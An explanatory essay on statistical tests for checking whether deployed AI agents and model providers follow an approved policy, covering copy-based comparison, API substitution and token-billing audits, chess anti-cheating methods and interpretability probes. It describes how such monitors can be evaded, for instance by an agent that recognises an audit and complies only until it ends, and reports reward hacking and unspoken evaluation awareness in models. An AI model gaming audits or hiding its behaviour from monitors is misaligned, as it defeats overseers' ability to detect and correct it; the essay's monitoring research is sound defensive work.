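A regret audit needs data on a seller's costs and sales but no prescribed strategy. Most of the other tests need a prescribed strategy, which a company that deploys an AI agent often doesn't have.

To run a likelihood-ratio test on a deployed agent, an observer needs a reference policy and the probability it gives to each action. The observer also needs a record of every situation the agent faced and what it did. The approved behaviour has to stay the same long enough for evidence to build up.

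| Requirement | Fixed bidding, trading or routing program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | The designer's rule, or an equilibrium that the designer computed | Instructions in ordinary language |
| Action probabilities | The program calculates them before each random choice | The model calculates them for each token, but not for each action |
| Record of situations and moves | The program's inputs and choices | The whole prompt, including earlier messages and results from other software |
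| Stable behaviour | Changes when the owner installs a new version | Can change when the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt |

A routing program that sends traffic down one road with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4 has these probabilities available each time it chooses. Its owner can log them with the choice, and the test then takes one multiplication per move.

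A language model writes its decision one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually after writing some reasoning. To find the probability that an agent will buy, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of every text that ends in a decision to buy, and there are far too many such texts to do this. Usually nobody has computed an equilibrium to compare the agent's play with, either. A negotiating agent may meet opponents whose payoffs nobody knows, and an instruction to get a good price while staying polite doesn't specify how often to make each offer.

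### Using an approved copy as the reference

The observer can avoid both problems by keeping a copy of the approved agent, giving it the same inputs as the deployed agent, and comparing their choices.

Suppose the approved version of a bidding agent bids aggressively 20% of the time, and an unauthorised change raises this to 40% in the deployed agent. When both versions are run on the same task, sometimes only one bids aggressively. If the deployed agent has not been changed, that one is equally likely to be either version, whatever the true probability of an aggressive bid. A gambler can therefore bet at even odds that it will be the deployed agent, and Ville's result limits false alarms even though nobody knows the 20% figure.

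After the change, the deployed agent bids aggressively when the copy does not in 32% of decisions, and the reverse happens in 12%. A gambler who bets in those proportions needs about 98 decisions on average to turn 1 unit into 100. An observer who knew both probabilities would need 44. Running the copy several times per decision brings the gambler's number closer to 44 but takes more computation.

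The copy must receive everything the deployed agent saw, and the observer has to decide what counts as an input. If someone tampers with the agent's prompt and the observer passes the altered prompt to the copy, both will misbehave in the same way and the test will detect nothing. If the observer gives the copy the original prompt, the test will also flag every harmless edit.

Another substitute is to test a narrower rule. If a trading agent must never hold more than a certain amount of a stock, a single breach is proof, without any statistics. Other rules limit how often something may happen. Suppose the agent is allowed to lose more than a set amount on at most 5% of days, but does so on 10%. A gambler who doubles their money on each such day and loses about 5% of it on every other day will have 100 times their starting money after about 223 trading days, or most of a year. This test needs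 neither a reference policy nor action probabilities, but it detects only large losses.

### Is the provider serving the right model?

Customers of language-model providers already have a monitoring problem of this kind. They send requests through an API and get back only text. A provider could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples from an API with samples from a reference copy of the model. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes to the model. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released.

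A difference doesn't prove that a provider cheated. Providers also compress models, add watermarks and choose their own settings, so the null hypothesis should include every legitimate way of serving the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests this composite null. The auditor runs each returned text through a local copy of the model and calculates

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

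where sₜ is how surprising token t is to the model, Hₜ is the surprise the model expects on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all the responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses with very high scores. The auditor therefore first adjusts the copy's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the scores average about zero. The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3. The alarm threshold is high enough that no more than 5% of simulated honest audits exceed it under any of the 16 to 19 legitimate configurations considered.

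An audit used 200 requests and cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, slightly above the intended 5%, presumably because the simulated configurations didn't match every real one. The dishonest providers were simulated using real responses from cheaper models. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

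One of the failures shows how much a test can miss when its null hypothesis is composite. In ordinary use, the test caught an older version of the model 69% of the time when the responses came from one host, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests made no difference. Two earlier tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, had no power against 10% substitution in the short-response settings once the researchers calibrated them to the same range of honest configurations.

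These are also fixed-sample tests, so repeating them increases the risk of a false alarm. At the honest endpoint with the 6.9% false-alarm rate, twelve independent monthly audits would have a 58% chance of producing at least one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They also discussed trusted execution environments, which don't depend on sampling. These are secure hardware that can certify which program it is running. They could provide direct evidence of the model's identity, but only if providers adopt them.

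### Auditing the bill

A provider can also serve the right model and overcharge for it. Providers usually charge by the token, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If the model produced "Morocco" as one token, the provider could report "Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three, and the customer would see the same word.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, detect this with a sequential bet. For each output, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the reported number to get the excess E. The auditor's evidence is then

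Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ), with M₀ = 1.

If the provider is honest, the average excess is zero and M is a martingale, so raising an alarm when M reaches 20 limits the chance of a false accusation to 5%. The payoff test of Gauthier and colleagues uses almost the same bet, with missed payoffs instead of extra tokens.

In simulations with three models, the audit raised no false alarms in 150 runs per model, each up to 100 outputs long. It caught the dishonest providers, which split up to three tokens per output, within about 70 outputs. That speed is plausible because, with the λ of 0.07 used for one model, one extra token per output raises the evidence by an average of 7%, so it would reach 20 after about 45 outputs if chance played no part.

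As in the payoff test, λ must be small enough to keep M from becoming negative. Artola Velasco and colleagues chose λ by checking 400 honest outputs and leaving a 10% margin, which makes a negative M unlikely but not impossible. They also prove that the audit always catches a dishonest provider eventually if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/i. But if λ starts at 0.07, detecting one extra token per output this way would take on the order of 10¹⁸ outputs. The experiments keep λ constant, which is far more practical, but the proof of detection then requires an extra condition.

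The auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, so either the weights must be public or the provider must cooperate. But the provider would find the audit hard to anticipate, because the auditor can use bills that customers saved before the provider knew about the audit.

### Ten thousand agents

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one agent can be far too high for a large group. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 agents, 10 of which are deviating, with a test that wrongly flags 1% of complying agents. The test will flag about 100 complying agents, so even if it catches all 10 deviators, only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

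If the agents make many moves, a stricter threshold solves this problem with little added delay. Under the e-BH rule, an alarm threshold of 10,000 flags all 10 deviators once the evidence against each reaches it, and keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at 10% or less. If the deviators favour rock as in the earlier examples, each needs about 156 moves on average to reach 10,000, compared with 78 to reach 100.

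CUSUM is harder to use on a group this large. If it raises a false alarm for each agent once every 10,000 moves on average, it would flag about one complying agent per round.

Retesting the flagged agents on new data is another way to remove alarms caused by chance. But it can't remove alarms with a harmless cause, because the cause will still be present in the second test. A model update, for example, can change the behaviour of every agent that uses the model. If hundreds of alarms arrive on the same day, the observer should check for an update before accusing anyone. After an authorised update, the observer needs a new reference copy and a fresh test.

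Providers' undocumented settings can have the same effect. *API-TAIL* reports an earlier finding that one model's own developer served it with a penalty that discourages repeated words. The paper's test clears the developer's endpoint only because its legitimate configurations include such penalties.

New opponents are easier to deal with. Scoring each move in its own situation still protects a complying agent from false alarms, and so does comparing the agent with an approved copy. But if the observer only compares the agent's current action frequencies with its past ones, a new opponent can easily trigger a false alarm.

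### What happened in chess

Chess officials have long judged players by their moves alone. A cheater typically gets moves from a chess engine, a program much stronger than any human. No rule prescribes how an honest player should move, so investigators compare a player's moves with a statistical model of equally skilled players.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, describe the system that Kenneth Regan developed and that FIDE, the international chess federation, uses. For each position i, the model estimates the probability rᵢ that an honest player of a given strength would choose the engine's favourite move. The system then compares the player's actual number of matches with the expected number:

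z = (Σ mᵢ − Σ rᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)),

where mᵢ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In practice, a z of around 4 raises a flag. If the model is right, an honest record reaches 4 about once in 32,000 times.

The threshold has to be high because so many people play. Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). If 0.1% of those closures were mistakes, 100 honest players would lose their accounts each month.

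A high threshold misses careful cheaters. In the same paper's experiments with games between engines, one well-chosen hint per game raised the average score to about 0.71, where 0.5 is even. Suppose a player makes 30 analysed moves per game and normally matches the engine on half of them. If one hint per game turns a miss into a match, the player's z will take about 120 games to reach 4 on average.

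This weakness makes it hard to clear anyone with a test. In 2022, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Regan found no statistical evidence of cheating in Niemann's recent over-the-board games. Niemann denied cheating over the board and sued, and the parties settled in 2023. A normal z-score was unlikely to satisfy his accusers, who could always argue that he had help too rarely for the test to detect it.

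Turk and Polson also point out that z doesn't account for which positions the player got right. Suppose an honest player finds the best move in 90% of easy positions and 30% of hard ones. A cheater who deliberately errs in easy positions and gets help in hard ones might lower the first figure to 70% and raise the second to 50%. In a game with 20 positions of each kind, both players average 24 matches, so z would not reveal the cheating. If the observer knew these probabilities, a likelihood ratio that scores each position separately would reach 100 after about one game.

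Turk and Polson propose a sequential test based on the order of play, particularly whether good moves tend to come just after hard positions. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, it raised no false alarms in 400 simulated honest matches of up to 60 games. It caught 98% of blatant cheaters (with a median delay of 14 games), 46% of moderate ones and almost no subtle ones. The simulated cheaters improved one move after a difficult position. Help on the difficult move itself would leave this signal at zero on average, so the test might do worse against real cheaters.

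### Compliance is not safety

An AI agent that follows its approved policy can still do harm. If a pricing agent's approved policy keeps prices high, the agent will pass every compliance test while overcharging customers. The test measures only how far the agent's behavior is from the reference policy, so the choice of reference policy matters more for safety than the choice of test.

Compliant agents can also cause harm as a group that can't be seen in any single agent's policy. If thousands of trading agents run the same approved policy, they may all sell at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using simulations to study risks from AI, including this kind of herding. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's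 Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility.

A justified departure from the policy, on the other hand, triggers an alarm. Suppose a trading policy halts trading in 0.1% of rounds, and a gambler who suspects too many halts bets 5% of their money on a halt each round. One halt multiplies the gambler's total by 50, and two in quick succession multiply it by almost 2,500. If the agent halted twice because its price data had failed, it did the right thing but still set off an alarm set at 100 times the starting money. The designer can prevent this by having the policy prescribe a halt when the data fail. But nobody can list every emergency in advance, so someone has to find out why an agent deviated before punishing it or switching it off.

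Financial firms and regulators are still deciding how much autonomy trading agents should have. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because agents might go rogue. In Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden says the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission scheduled a panel for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules should apply when agents trade on someone's behalf, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

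Some regulators use AI to monitor exposures and communications, as Davis (2026) describes in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*. But no authority appears to be testing an individual agent's trades against a reference policy. The closest working examples are audits of language-model providers.

### Reading the model's internal activity

An observer who can see inside a model may not have to infer everything from its moves. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on this because reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

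A statistical test of moves keeps its power when the reasoning disappears, because it uses only the moves. Its main disadvantages are that it needs many moves and can't explain them. Monitoring the model's internal activity could help with both. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes, simple detectors that read this internal activity, to catch reward hacking in real time.

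*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model is trained to describe an internal state in words, and another is trained to reconstruct the state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this.

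That finding also matters for tests of behaviour, because an agent that recognises an audit could comply until the audit ends. If an observer monitors all of the agent's ordinary work, there is no separate audit for the agent to recognise.

Internal monitoring requires access to the model, and its results are harder to interpret as evidence. A prescribed strategy gives the exact probability of each move, but nobody knows in advance how often a complying agent will produce a suspicious internal reading. Lindsey writes that evaluating, improving and deploying such monitoring has become more urgent.

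The observer could estimate normal readings from the approved agent's past work and use them in a sequential test. The formula that Turk and Polson use for chess games would multiply the evidence by about 4.5 for a reading so high that only 1% of approved runs reach it, and by 0.64 for a median reading. Four such high readings in a row would raise the evidence from 1 to almost 400. The limit on false alarms would hold only if the approved runs resembled the agent's current work, so an unfamiliar task could make a complying agent look suspicious.
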